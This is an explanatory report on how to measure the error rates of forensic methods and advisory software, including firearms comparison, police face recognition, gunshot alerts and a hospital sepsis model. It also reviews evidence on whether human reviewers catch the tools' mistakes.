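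The FBI and the Ames Laboratory, a government research laboratory in Iowa, tested firearms examiners. In *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part 1*, Chumbley, Morris and colleagues (2021) report that 173 volunteers took part. In each task, an examiner compared one bullet or cartridge case with two fired from a single gun. In about a third of the sets, all three came from the same gun. The researchers chose guns and ammunition that tend to leave ambiguous marks, and the laboratory separated the staff who communicated with examiners from those who knew the answers.

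In the first round, examiners made 4,320 comparisons of bullets and 4,320 of cartridge cases. When the items came from different guns, examiners declared a false match in 0.7 percent of bullet comparisons and 0.9 percent of cartridge case comparisons. About 80 percent of examiners made no outright errors on bullets, while the six most error-prone examiners made 33 of the 112 errors in the round.

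PCAST explained why earlier firearms studies had produced far lower error rates. In four of them, the gun that fired each test bullet was always among the choices, so an examiner could get every answer right by picking the closest match. Examiners in those studies gave 2 wrong answers out of more than 10,000. Another study included a few samples from a gun that was not among the choices. For those samples, 4 of the 192 definite answers were false matches, or about 1 in 48, which is roughly 100 times the error rate in the four studies.

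Face recognition tests have the same weakness if every person in the test is in the database. Such a test never includes a search in which all the candidates are innocent, though such searches are common in police work.

### How to count "inconclusive"

Examiners in the firearms study often answered "inconclusive," and the reported error rate depends heavily on how the researchers count those answers. The table uses the study's own counts for bullets, leaving out a few unusable responses.

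| Treatment of "inconclusive" | Error rate when the guns were different | Error rate when the gun was the same |
|---|---|---|
| Not an error | 20 of 2,842 (0.7 percent) | 41 of 1,405 (2.9 percent) |
| Left out of the calculation | 20 of 981 (2.0 percent) | 41 of 1,117 (3.7 percent) |
| An error | 1,881 of 2,842 (66 percent) | 329 of 1,405 (23 percent) |

According to *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022), researchers almost always count an inconclusive answer as correct. Under that scoring, an examiner who always answered "inconclusive" would get a perfect score. The false negative rate measures how often examiners rule out the right gun. According to *The Neglected Error* (2024), this rate can look lower than it really is when examiners answer "inconclusive" instead of ruling a gun out.

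Counting every inconclusive answer as an error seems too harsh. A bullet may carry too few marks for anyone to tell whether a particular gun fired it, and an examiner who says so is right. PCAST's method of leaving these answers out is more useful to a court, because it shows how often examiners are wrong when they give a definite answer. But it assumes that examiners are as cautious at work as in a test.

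Firearms examiners may call comparisons inconclusive more often in studies than in real cases. Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026) reports that examiners in one survey called about 20 percent of their real cases inconclusive, while the rate in studies has exceeded 50 percent. If examiners in the Ames study had given a definite answer for 1,000 of the inconclusive pairs from different guns, and had been wrong on 5 percent of them, false matches would have risen from 20 to 70, or about 2.5 percent of the total. The comparison with the survey is rough because the researchers chose difficult samples on purpose.

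More direct evidence comes from the crime laboratory in Houston, which slipped mock cases into examiners' ordinary work and gave a gift card to anyone who spotted one. Examiners who wrongly flagged a real case as a test paid the director a dollar. According to a 2025 analysis by the psychologist Nicholas Scurich and colleagues, examiners were 43.5 percent more likely to answer "inconclusive" when they recognized a case as a test.

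Only 3 of the 11 examiners recognized tests, so this number is uncertain. Todd Weller, a forensic scientist, told Undark that comparing one laboratory's tests with national studies was "comparing apples to oranges." The journal that published the analysis has opened an investigation after receiving complaints about it. But the result is what one would expect if examiners risk an error when they give a definite answer but not when they answer "inconclusive."

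Some statisticians go further and reject the existing firearms studies altogether. *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons* (2024) reviews their design and analysis. Maria Cuellar, who co-wrote the review, told Undark that the true error rate is unknown, but she did not say it was necessarily high. Another statistician, Alicia Carriquiry, agreed that the rate is unknown but said that firearms comparison is not junk science, because good microscopes and statistical methods produce good results.

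Software can also give inconclusive results, for instance when a face search returns an empty list. A tester should publish the number of right, wrong and empty results separately, so readers can calculate any of the three rates.

### Replies to the 2016 report

The day after PCAST published its report, the American Congress of Forensic Science Laboratories objected in its *Response to Forensic Science in Federal Criminal Courts* (2016) that the report put commonly used methods in an unfavorable light. PCAST (2017) replied in an addendum that experience and judgment are important in forensic work, but that only testing can show how reliable a method is.

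The Justice Department published a longer rebuttal in January 2021, after several courts had cited PCAST when limiting what firearms examiners could say. It made three objections:

- Examiners compare patterns by eye and give their conclusions in words, so the rules of measurement science don't apply to them.
- There is no single accepted way to validate a method, and PCAST was wrong to insist on its own list of design criteria.
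- No single error rate applies to every laboratory, examiner and case.

The objection about measurement is weak, because a home pregnancy test also gives its answer in words and its maker can still count how often it is wrong. The Innocence Project (2021), which works to free wrongly convicted people, replied that the department had missed PCAST's point.

The department's argument about study design is stronger, since a study that falls short of one criterion can still be informative. It is also right that error rates vary. In the earlier Ames study on which PCAST relied, 5 of the 218 examiners made 20 of the 22 false matches, so the average rate described few of them accurately. That variation is a reason to test each laboratory and examiner as well as the method, but pointing it out doesn't help a court or a police chief who has no error rate at all.

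### A test protocol for an advisory tool

The forensic studies suggest how to test an advisory tool. The steps below use a police face search as the example, but most apply equally to software that flags patients or insurance claims.

1. Decide in advance what counts as an error and how to score an empty or uncertain result.
2. Use inputs like the real ones. For a face search, this means dark, angled frames from shop cameras, including the kinds of edits that officers make.
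3. Make sure of the true answers. The tester can film volunteers with ordinary security cameras and put older photographs of some of them in the database.
4. Leave the other volunteers out of the database, so that every candidate returned for them is wrong.
5. Have someone with no stake in the result choose the images and score the answers, without showing them to the vendor beforehand.
6. Test the whole search, including the officer's choice from the candidate list, preferably without telling the officer which requests are tests.
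7. Report results separately by sex, age, race and image quality, with the number of searches behind each rate.
8. Repeat the test after any change to the software, its settings or the database.

Getting realistic inputs is often the hardest part of testing. Until recently, firearms studies used clean bullets, although a bullet from a shooting may be damaged from passing through a person and hitting a wall. Hicklin, Parks and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Bullet Comparison Decisions by Forensic Examiners*, said that no earlier study had measured accuracy on damaged bullets. They had 49 examiners make 3,156 comparisons that included damaged bullets.

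Past cases cost nothing to use as test material, but they are a biased sample. An agency knows the answer mainly in cases it solved, and it may have solved them because the search worked.

Hidden tests should be easier to run on software than on firearms examiners. One Houston examiner recognized a mock case because the firearm smelled too old. Ulery and colleagues noted that an agency with fully electronic casework could insert test data into it. A face search usually starts with a digital image, so a police department could submit a few volunteers' pictures each month as ordinary requests, as long as somebody stopped officers from acting on the results.

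The table shows invented results for a test with 2,000 searches, half of them for people who were not in the database.

| Result of the search and the officer's review | Person in the database | Person not in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Correct person named | 800 | 0 |
| Wrong person named | 30 | 80 |
| Nobody named | 170 | 920 |

A vendor that tested only people in the database could truthfully report that its tool named the wrong person in 3 percent of searches, even though the rate is 8 percent when the person isn't in the database. The chance that a particular lead is right also depends on how often the department searches for people who aren't in its database.

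Small tests can't show that errors are rare. If the true error rate were 1 percent, a tester who ran 300 searches would have about a 5 percent chance of seeing no errors. As a rule of thumb, when a test of n searches produces no errors, the true rate could be as high as about 3 divided by n. Each fingerprint examiner in the 2011 study saw an average of 33 pairs from different fingers, so an examiner who made no false matches on those pairs could still have a false match rate of about 9 percent.

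This makes detailed results expensive. To show that the error rate is below 1 percent for each of four groups of people at each of three levels of image quality, a tester would need at least 300 searches for each of the 12 combinations, or 3,600 in all, and more if any errors turned up. A small police department can't afford that alone, but a state agency could run the test once for every department that uses the same system and settings.

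### What NIST's face recognition tests measure

The best-known tests of face recognition come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory. Developers submit algorithms, and NIST runs them on large collections of photographs that the developers haven't seen. NIST has no stake in which algorithm does best and reports new results regularly, so its tests meet several of the protocol's conditions.

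In July 2024, an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed the right person in only 0.15 percent of searches at a fixed false alarm rate, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). In August 2026, the French company IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced top results in the latest round of testing, which used a database of 12 million people.

NIST measures accuracy differently for automated uses and police investigations. For automated uses such as boarding an aircraft, the software reports a match only if the similarity score is above a threshold. NIST then counts misses, when the software fails to find someone who is in the database, and false alarms, when it matches someone to another person's picture. For police investigations, NIST sets the threshold at zero and checks whether the right person is at or near the top of the list of candidates.

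If no threshold is set, the software returns candidates even for a person who is not in the database, and the error rate then depends on whether the officer rejects them all. Testing how well the software finds people who are in the database does not measure how often officers do this.

NIST's photographs are also much better than most that police search with. NIST (2020) reported that the lowest error rates came from mugshots, which were mostly excellent pictures of cooperative people. NIST also tests on poorer pictures, including webcam photographs and profile views. Its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) traced many of the remaining errors to aging, injuries and poor images. In such cases the software can still find the right person, but the score is too weak to tell the match from a false one.

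Even with a perfect set of images, NIST's tests would differ from police use in other ways. NIST tests prototypes from developers' laboratories, and a police department may have an older version with different settings. Some officers have pasted open eyes onto a closed-eyed face before searching, which NIST does not do in its tests. NIST also tests the algorithm without the officer who chooses from the list.

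In 2020 James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, estimated that the software would misidentify people about 96 percent of the time if his officers relied on it alone. His estimate was an impression rather than a measurement, and it may have included searches that produced nothing useful. It doesn't necessarily contradict NEC's 0.15 percent, because the two figures describe different images and tasks.

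In *A Forensic Without the Science*, a 2022 report from Georgetown University's Center on Privacy & Technology, Clare Garvie drew on computer science, psychology and forensic research to conclude that face recognition, as police were using it, was "likely an unreliable source of identity evidence." One reason was that mistakes by the algorithm and the officer can compound each other. Garvie warned courts against repeating the mistakes they had made with older forensic methods.

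"Likely" was the right word because Garvie inferred the reliability of the whole search from research on its parts. The algorithms have improved since 2022, so the report's account of them is partly out of date, but its criticism that the search had not been tested as a whole is less dated.

In 2025, Cuellar and two colleagues degraded computer-generated faces with blur, low resolution, poor lighting and changes of angle, then searched for them with a publicly available algorithm. As image quality fell, the software missed more people, but false matches were most common near the original quality. Errors were more frequent for female and Black faces. The researchers found the software considerably more accurate than many traditional forensic methods, even on the worst images. They tested one algorithm on synthetic faces and used no human reviewers, so the results can't be applied directly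 to a police department.

Britain's National Physical Laboratory came closer to real use by testing the face search in the Police National Database, which police forces across the country share. Its results, published in December 2025, showed that at one of the settings tested, when the person was not in the database, the search wrongly returned a candidate for 0.04 percent of white people, 4.0 percent of Asian people and 5.5 percent of Black people. The rate for Black people was more than 100 times the rate for white people, a difference that a single average would have hidden.

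According to the *Guardian*, police leaders had raised the threshold to reduce these differences, then reversed the decision a month later because forces complained about getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56 percent to 14 percent. Some of the lost leads were presumably correct, but the figures don't show how many. The forces were therefore choosing between settings by how many leads each produced, without knowing how many correct ones they would lose.

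### Virginia's 98 percent rule

Since July 2022, Virginia law has allowed police to use a face recognition algorithm only if it has achieved a true positive rate of at least 98 percent in a NIST test, on one or more datasets relevant to the application. Performance must also vary only minimally by race, skin tone, ethnicity and sex, and vendors must provide new results every year.

This is stricter than most American law, which requires no test, and the annual results are a sensible way to deal with updates. But a true positive rate measures only how often the software finds people who are in the database. An algorithm could meet the 98 percent standard and still return a similar-looking stranger for everyone who isn't in the database. The requirement that differences between groups be small doesn't solve this, because an algorithm can return wrong matches equally often for every group.

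The 98 percent standard is also easy to reach on good photographs. An algorithm that misses 0.15 percent of people finds 99.85 percent of them. The rule's effect therefore depends on what counts as a relevant dataset. It removes only weak products if mugshots are enough, but far fewer algorithms might pass if the state required images like those from shop cameras, and the result would be more useful to a detective. To protect people from wrongful arrest, a legislature would also need to set a maximum false positive rate for searches in which the person is not in the database.

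### Gunshot alerts in New York City

Some tools can be checked after deployment because people investigate the tools' reports. ShotSpotter uses microphones to detect gunfire and estimate its location. Its staff review the sound and send an alert to the police. The alert is a lead, since officers decide what to do when they arrive.

In June 2024 New York City's comptroller, Brad Lander, published an audit of the police department's contract for the system. The auditors looked at sample months in 2022 and 2023 and found that officers had confirmed a shooting after between 8 and 20 percent of alerts. The results for June 2023 were typical:

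| What officers found | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13 percent |
| Could not confirm a shooting | 771 | 82 percent |
| Decided there had been no shooting | 47 | 5 percent |
| Total | 940 | 100 percent |

The auditors calculated that officers had spent about 427 hours that month on alerts they could not confirm. The contract set an accuracy target of 90 percent, and the company mostly met it. But the company's score depended mainly on not missing real shootings, so sending too many alerts did little to lower it.

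SoundThinking, which makes ShotSpotter, replied that the audit misunderstood the system, because an unconfirmed alert is not the same as a false one. People who fire guns run away, witnesses keep quiet, and officers may not find the casings in the dark. The company has long advertised 97 percent accuracy, and a consulting firm it hired reviewed that figure. The figure relies on police customers to report mistakes, so an alert counts as correct if nobody complains about it.

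The dispute over inconclusive answers arises here too, with much more uncertainty. If the officers' findings are correct, at least 47 of the 940 alerts, or 5 percent, were false. If the 771 unconfirmed alerts were also false, the rate was 87 percent. Neither the audit nor the company's reply can narrow this range, because nobody knows what happened at those 771 locations.

A city could better estimate how often its gunshot detection tool is wrong by testing it with sounds whose source is known. Police could fire blanks, set off fireworks or make a car backfire at different times and places, without telling the company's reviewers when or where. They could also send investigators to search a random sample of unconfirmed sites in daylight. These tests would cost money, but the city already pays for hundreds of hours of officers' time every month to respond to alerts.

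The comptroller advised the police not to renew the contract without a more thorough evaluation. The city renewed it that December for three more years. The audit's percentages show that a single alert is a weak reason to stop someone who happens to be nearby. They can't settle whether the tool is worth using, because the police may reasonably value an alert that leads them to a wounded person even if many others lead nowhere.

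### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals can check a warning system against patients' later diagnoses, which are more dependable evidence than a search for casings. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment improves a patient's chances. Epic Systems' medical records software, used by many American hospitals, included a model that continually scored each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals used the model, although outsiders had published little about its accuracy.

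In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. This is called external validation, because the researchers were independent of the developer and the developer had not used these patients' data to build the model.

The researchers first measured how well the model ranked patients. When they compared a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis with one who didn't, the model had given the higher score to the patient who developed sepsis 63 percent of the time. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, and Epic's own documents had reported between 76 and 83 percent.

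The alerts performed poorly too. At a threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model flagged 18 percent of all stays but missed 67 percent of the sepsis cases. Only 12 percent of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case. The model caught sepsis that doctors had failed to treat promptly in just 183 cases, or 7 percent of the total. That last figure is the most useful to a hospital, because an alert about a patient already on antibiotics adds little.

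Epic objected that the researchers had not first adjusted the model to the hospital, as Epic advised customers to do. This is a fair point about how well the model could perform, but a hospital that skipped the adjustment would have got something like the Michigan results. A 2023 study of nine hospitals in another network found that the model's ranking accuracy varied from 55 to 73 percent, so a test at one hospital doesn't show how accurate the model will be at another.

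The health news site STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model. The company changed its definition of when sepsis begins and recommended that hospitals train the new version on their own patients before using it. The Michigan figures and Epic's original score therefore don't give the error rate of the new version, and a hospital would have to test it to find out.

Researchers at Michigan tested the original model again in 2024 and found that its accuracy depended on when the scores were made. When they counted scores from the whole hospital stay, including those made after sepsis had developed, the model ranked patients correctly 87 percent of the time. This fell to 62 percent when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53 percent when they used only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the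 blood.

The model's late scores were probably accurate because doctors had already noticed that the patient was ill, and the model was picking up signs of their suspicions, such as the tests and treatments they had ordered. A tester should therefore score a warning only if it arrives before the people it is meant to warn have acted, and should check whether any of the tool's inputs come from their earlier decisions.

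## Testing whether the human reviewer catches the errors

A tool that is often wrong does less harm if the people who read its output notice the mistakes. Labeling the output advisory relies on this, but in experiments reviewers miss many errors, and wrong advice can leave them less accurate than no advice.

### Why people miss errors

The best-known reason reviewers miss errors is automation bias, which researchers first described in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning. People with this bias fail to look for contrary evidence and disregard it when they have it. For example, the officer who arrested Jason Killinger in Reno had a genuine driver's license in front of him and still trusted the casino's software.

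The order of a list can mislead people too. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) describes a 2012 experiment in which researchers shuffled the results of fingerprint database searches before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one.

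Other facts about a case can change how an examiner reads the same evidence. In a small 2006 experiment, fingerprint examiners changed 17 percent of their own earlier judgments after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi.

Workload also matters, because reviewers may rely more on the AI when they are rushed. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025) reports this effect. Long runs of correct outputs may be just as harmful, because people are worse at spotting mismatched faces when mismatches are rare.

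Accepting an output can also be the safest choice for the reviewer even when it is bad for the person affected. A doctor who dismisses a sepsis alert for a patient who then dies will have to explain the decision, but will rarely be asked about an unnecessary blood test. The Polish clerks who almost never changed the computer's profiles feared trouble with their supervisors.

### The Brandon Mayfield case

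On March 11, 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a plastic bag of detonators and sent a digital image of it to the FBI through Interpol. An FBI examiner marked the print's features and searched databases holding the prints of more than 47 million people. One search returned 20 candidates. The fourth was Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon whose prints were on file from a teenage arrest.

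The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, later reconstructed what each reviewer did.

| Who compared the prints | What they concluded |
|---|---|
| First FBI examiner | A match; he then stopped checking the other candidates on that list |
| Unit chief | Agreed, although one area of the print gave him "heartburn from the get-go" |
| Official verifier, a retired examiner with 35 years' experience | A match |
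| Two more FBI examiners, asked informally | Both saw differences, but neither had time to finish and neither formally objected |
| Spanish police laboratory, April 13 | Not a match |
| Independent expert appointed by the court, May 19 | A match |

The FBI put Mayfield under 24-hour surveillance and secretly searched his home and office, but found nothing linking him to the bombings. When the Spanish disagreed with the FBI laboratory, it said it was "absolutely confident" in the match before finding out why they disagreed. FBI and Spanish examiners met on April 21, and the Spanish agreed only to look again. But the FBI described the meeting so ambiguously in its affidavits that the judge apparently thought the Spanish had accepted the match.

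Agents arrested Mayfield on May 6 as a material witness, meaning someone whose testimony a court may need. On May 19, the day the court's expert agreed with the FBI, Spanish police reported that the print belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. The court released Mayfield after two weeks in custody, and the FBI withdrew its identification four days later.

Daoud's prints were not in the FBI's database, so every candidate the search returned was wrong. The search was designed to find the most similar prints on file, and among millions of people it found one that was unusually close. As many as ten features of the Madrid print were arranged the same way as features on Mayfield's finger.

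The Inspector General concluded that, after finding the ten features, the examiners reasoned backward from Mayfield's clear print and began to "find" other features in the blurry one because they had seen them in his. When one area didn't fit, they explained it away as a second touch, perhaps by another person, although the ridges ran consistently across the gap.

The examiners didn't know Mayfield's religion when they identified him, but by the time Spain objected they had learned that he was a Muslim who had represented a convicted terrorist. One examiner admitted that the laboratory might have been more skeptical if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman," a harmless character from television advertisements.

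The case better shows how a large search can make the reviewer's task harder. When the right person is missing from the database, the software presents the wrong people whom a reviewer will find hardest to reject. The case is a less clear example of automation bias. The investigators rejected the theory that the examiners had trusted the computer too much, because the first examiner had searched at least seven other prints from Madrid without declaring a match.

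It is also unclear how far the official verifier deferred to his colleague. He knew that another examiner had declared a match, but he declined to be interviewed. The court's expert, who had no colleague to defer to, made the same mistake. The FBI nevertheless promised to use blind verification, in which the second examiner does not know the first one's answer, and to include decoy prints that do not match.

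According to the same office's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), the laboratory had begun using blind verification in its riskiest cases, such as those that depended on a single print. Examiners also had to record what they saw in a crime scene print before looking at any known prints. In ordinary cases, the verifier still knew the first examiner's conclusion and which finger to look at.

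### Choosing from a list of faces

In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White, Dunn and colleagues gave people the kind of list that Australian passport officers check for fraud. Each list showed a passport applicant's photograph and eight similar faces that software had picked from more than a million passport pictures. Half of the lists included an older picture of the applicant. Participants each judged 180 lists, with 18 seconds per list to pick out the older picture or say that it wasn't there.

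| Group | Number of people | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6 percent |
| Passport officers who review such lists | 24 | 48.1 percent |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1 percent |

Answering "not there" every time would have scored 50 percent, slightly more than the passport officers scored, but would have caught no frauds. Officers with more years of service did no better. Individual officers and examiners ranged from about 20 to 85 percent correct, so an agency could improve accuracy a lot by using a face matching test to choose reviewers.

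The photographs were good official portraits, but the older ones of adults had been taken almost ten years earlier on average. True matches were also far more common in the experiment than in the officers' real work, where by one estimate about 1 passport application in 400 is fraudulent. White and colleagues suggested that agencies insert known matches into daily work to find out how well people perform on the job.

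This experiment measured how well people choose from a list, but not how the software's opinion affects their judgment. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) isolated that effect with 376 volunteers. The study excluded 33 for misjudging pictures of celebrities, and the rest compared 12 difficult pairs of faces. Some saw an answer ("same person" or "different people") with each pair, supposedly from a computer or another person. The answers were right half the time.

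| What volunteers were told | Said "same" about two different people | Said "same" about one person |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19 percent | 70 percent |
| "Different people" | 17 percent | 66 percent |
| "Same person" | 25 percent | 72 percent |

Volunteers made about 50% more false matches when they were told "same person" than when they were told "different people". They were swayed equally by the computer and the human, although more of them had said they distrusted other people's judgment than the computer's.

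Howard and colleagues also analyzed how well the volunteers told faces apart, separately from how much resemblance they required before saying "same." The labels lowered or raised the resemblance they required but did not measurably affect how well they told faces apart. Telling reviewers to look more carefully may therefore do little good, because these volunteers seem to have been looking carefully already. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that the software's answer had more influence when masks made the faces harder to compare.

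Stewart and Kukucka's experiment was closer to a police search. Their 149 online participants compared real surveillance pictures of suspects with three candidates each, all presumably innocent. In one search, participants saw a randomly assigned confidence score beside each face. On average, they rated the similarity of candidates with a score of 98 at 4.2 out of 7, against 3.2 for those with a score of 84. But participants who picked someone chose the candidates with high, middle and low scores about equally often.

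In the other search, participants read a random detail about each candidate. Of those who picked someone, 51 percent chose the man who had supposedly committed similar crimes before, 26 percent chose the man who had supposedly been in prison at the time of the robbery, and 23 percent chose the man with a military record. This result is directly relevant to real searches because police systems often show arrest records beside the candidates.

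The experiment can't show that stories mislead people more than numbers do, since all the faces in the first search were white and all those in the second were Black. The participants were also amateurs, and most failed an attention check. Still, 74 percent picked an innocent person in the first search and 57 percent did in the second. Many people therefore chose somebody merely because the software had shown them three faces.

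### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Wrong advice affects trained professionals as well as amateurs. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms using suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
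|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 percent | 19.8 percent |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 percent | 24.8 percent |
| Very experienced | 82.3 percent | 45.5 percent |

The researchers invented the suggestions, so a hospital can't assume that its own radiologists would be fooled as often. But the most experienced radiologists in the study still misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

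A further worry is that language models express mistakes fluently and confidently. A 2025 trial in Pakistan tested this on 44 physicians with 20 hours of training in using AI. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that the physicians diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers had inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's suggestions for one group, which scored about 14 percentage points lower than the other, according to the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

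About 70 percent of the physicians consulted the model, so the effect on those who read a wrong suggestion may have been larger. The trial shows that the training was not enough, but without an untrained group it can't show whether the training helped.

In the 2026 study *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians with AI support were right 62.5 percent of the time when the AI was right and 40 percent of the time when it was wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, also from 2026, found that radiology residents with more training were influenced much less by a language model's estimates in breast imaging. That study had only about 20 residents, who read written descriptions instead of scans.

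### When people and software do better together

The experiments with deliberately wrong advice show what happens when a tool fails, but not whether it helps overall. If a tool is right more often than the reviewer, the reviewer will usually be more accurate by deferring to it. In Carragher and Hancock (2022), *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, people's accuracy rose by a large margin, between 0.73 and 1.46 standard deviations, when they were given the answers of a highly accurate face matching system.

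However, the people using the system were less accurate than the system alone. They overruled many of its correct answers and often failed to correct its mistakes, even on pairs that people normally find easy. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, made the task more realistic by using a real system's answers and showing different people in only 10 percent of the pairs. The system helped, but it could also bias its users. Showing them a similarity score instead of a yes or no did not make them more accurate.

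A team does better than either member when the two make different mistakes and judge independently. Phillips and colleagues (2018) had facial examiners and algorithms rate the same pairs of faces. Averaging one examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's was more accurate than using either alone. The examiners never saw the algorithm's ratings, so the algorithm could not influence theirs.

Reviewers can also gain from AI without working independently of it. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 100,000 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system of two readers. They needed 44 percent fewer readings and had about the same rate of false alarms (Hernström and colleagues, 2025). The software decided which scans needed a second reader and marked suspicious areas. It was a real product giving its real answers,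 and was presumably wrong far less often than the simulated system that misled the 27 radiologists, which was wrong 12 times in 40.

### Warnings, explanations and training

A disclaimer is the easiest remedy, but the evidence that it works is poor. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, showed people pairs of faces with labels that were sometimes wrong. Participants were less accurate when the label was wrong, even if the researchers had told them to ignore the labels. A line at the top of a police report saying that a match is only a lead is a weaker instruction than that. It may still lead officers to look for other evidence, but it probably won't stop them from seeing a resemblance.

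Explanations seem to help reviewers only a little. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with breathing failure. Advice from a deliberately biased AI model reduced their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray it had relied on, their accuracy fell by 9.1 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The highlights sometimes pointed to irrelevant areas, such as bone, and clinicians could have taken that as a warning. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, concludes that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can occasionally increase trust in wrong advice.

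The evidence on whether training helps is mixed. Specialist facial examiners outperformed ordinary passport officers, but they may have been better at matching faces before they were trained. White and colleagues report that feedback on each decision can improve face matching, but few detectives get that feedback. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2023 that only 5 percent of FBI agents who used face recognition had completed a course on it.

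*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (2026) recommends training simulations that deliberately give clinicians wrong AI advice. It also advises clinicians to assess the patient before reading the tool's advice. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that participants in a University of Washington hiring experiment copied biased AI recommendations, but that the bias fell by a modest 13 percent when they first took a test of their own unconscious associations.

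Changing the order of the reviewer's work looks more promising. Stewart and Kukucka recommend hiding scores and arrest records, shuffling the candidates, and revealing the score only after the reviewer has recorded a decision. The reviewer may then change the decision, but the change stays on file. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested related designs with 199 people, including one that made them decide before seeing the AI's suggestion. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but participants liked them least. A manager who chooses software based on staff preferences may therefore buy a version with which reviewers catch fewer errors.

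### Ben Green's argument against human oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies and found that they relied on people to correct algorithms, although most research suggested that people can't do this reliably. Green concluded that by promising a safeguard that doesn't work, these policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed tools. They also shift the blame from agencies and vendors to the person at the end of the process. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, for example, answered Robert Dillon's lawsuit by pointing to the arresting officer.

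Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. An agency would have to show in advance that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and that its proposed human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to review and approve the plan.

Critics can reply that catching errors isn't the only reason to involve a person. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists other roles, such as giving reasons, protecting people's dignity and taking responsibility. Someone who loses a benefit may reasonably want an official to hear them out, even if the official is no more accurate than the software. But an agency that keeps a person for this reason should say so and not count that person as protection against wrong outputs.

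Others think better design can make oversight work. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) argues that deferring to software interferes with people's duty to exercise their own judgment. It suggests tools that prompt users to reflect or give them reasons to doubt an output. Such tools are compatible with Green's proposal, provided someone tests whether they work.

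The most practical objection to Green's demand for proof is that a weak reviewer may still be better than none. A reviewer who catches 40 percent of errors prevents harm, and a small agency might be unable to afford the proof. Green's argument is strongest where an agency uses the reviewer to justify a tool it would otherwise reject, because the agency ought to know what share of errors the reviewer catches if its decision depends on it.

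### Inserting known errors

An organization can measure the share of an advisory tool's errors that its reviewers catch by slipping wrong outputs into their ordinary work. Airports already do something similar when they project images of weapons onto X-rays of passengers' bags.

1. Collect real mistakes the tool has made, or create similar ones. For a face search, the closest lookalikes of volunteers outside the database will do.
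2. Tell reviewers that tests take place, but not which cases are tests. Insert them rarely, perhaps one in every 100 outputs, so that reviewers don't come to expect errors.
3. Have someone outside the team keep the list of test cases and stop them before anyone acts on them. A hospital should use copies of old records instead of altering the advice on current patients.
4. Count how many inserted errors the reviewers reject. Using cases with known answers, count how many correct outputs they reject too.
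5. Give the same cases to other reviewers without the tool's answer. If they make fewer mistakes, the tool is misleading the people it advises.
6. Tell reviewers their results afterward, and repeat the test when the tool, the screen layout or the workload changes.

The number of errors that survive review is then simple to calculate:

surviving errors = number of outputs × tool's error rate × (1 − share of errors caught)

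If a tool is wrong in 5 percent of 10,000 outputs, it makes 500 errors. Reviewers who catch 40 percent of them stop 200 and let 300 through. Cutting the tool's error rate to 3 percent would reduce the number that get through to 180, and so would raising the share caught to 64 percent. A manager can compare the cost of the two improvements.

If the organization inserted 100 errors and reviewers caught 40, the true share they catch could plausibly be anywhere from 31 to 50 percent, so between about 250 and 345 of the 500 errors would get past them. The 40 percent estimate will be too high if the inserted errors are easier to spot than real ones.

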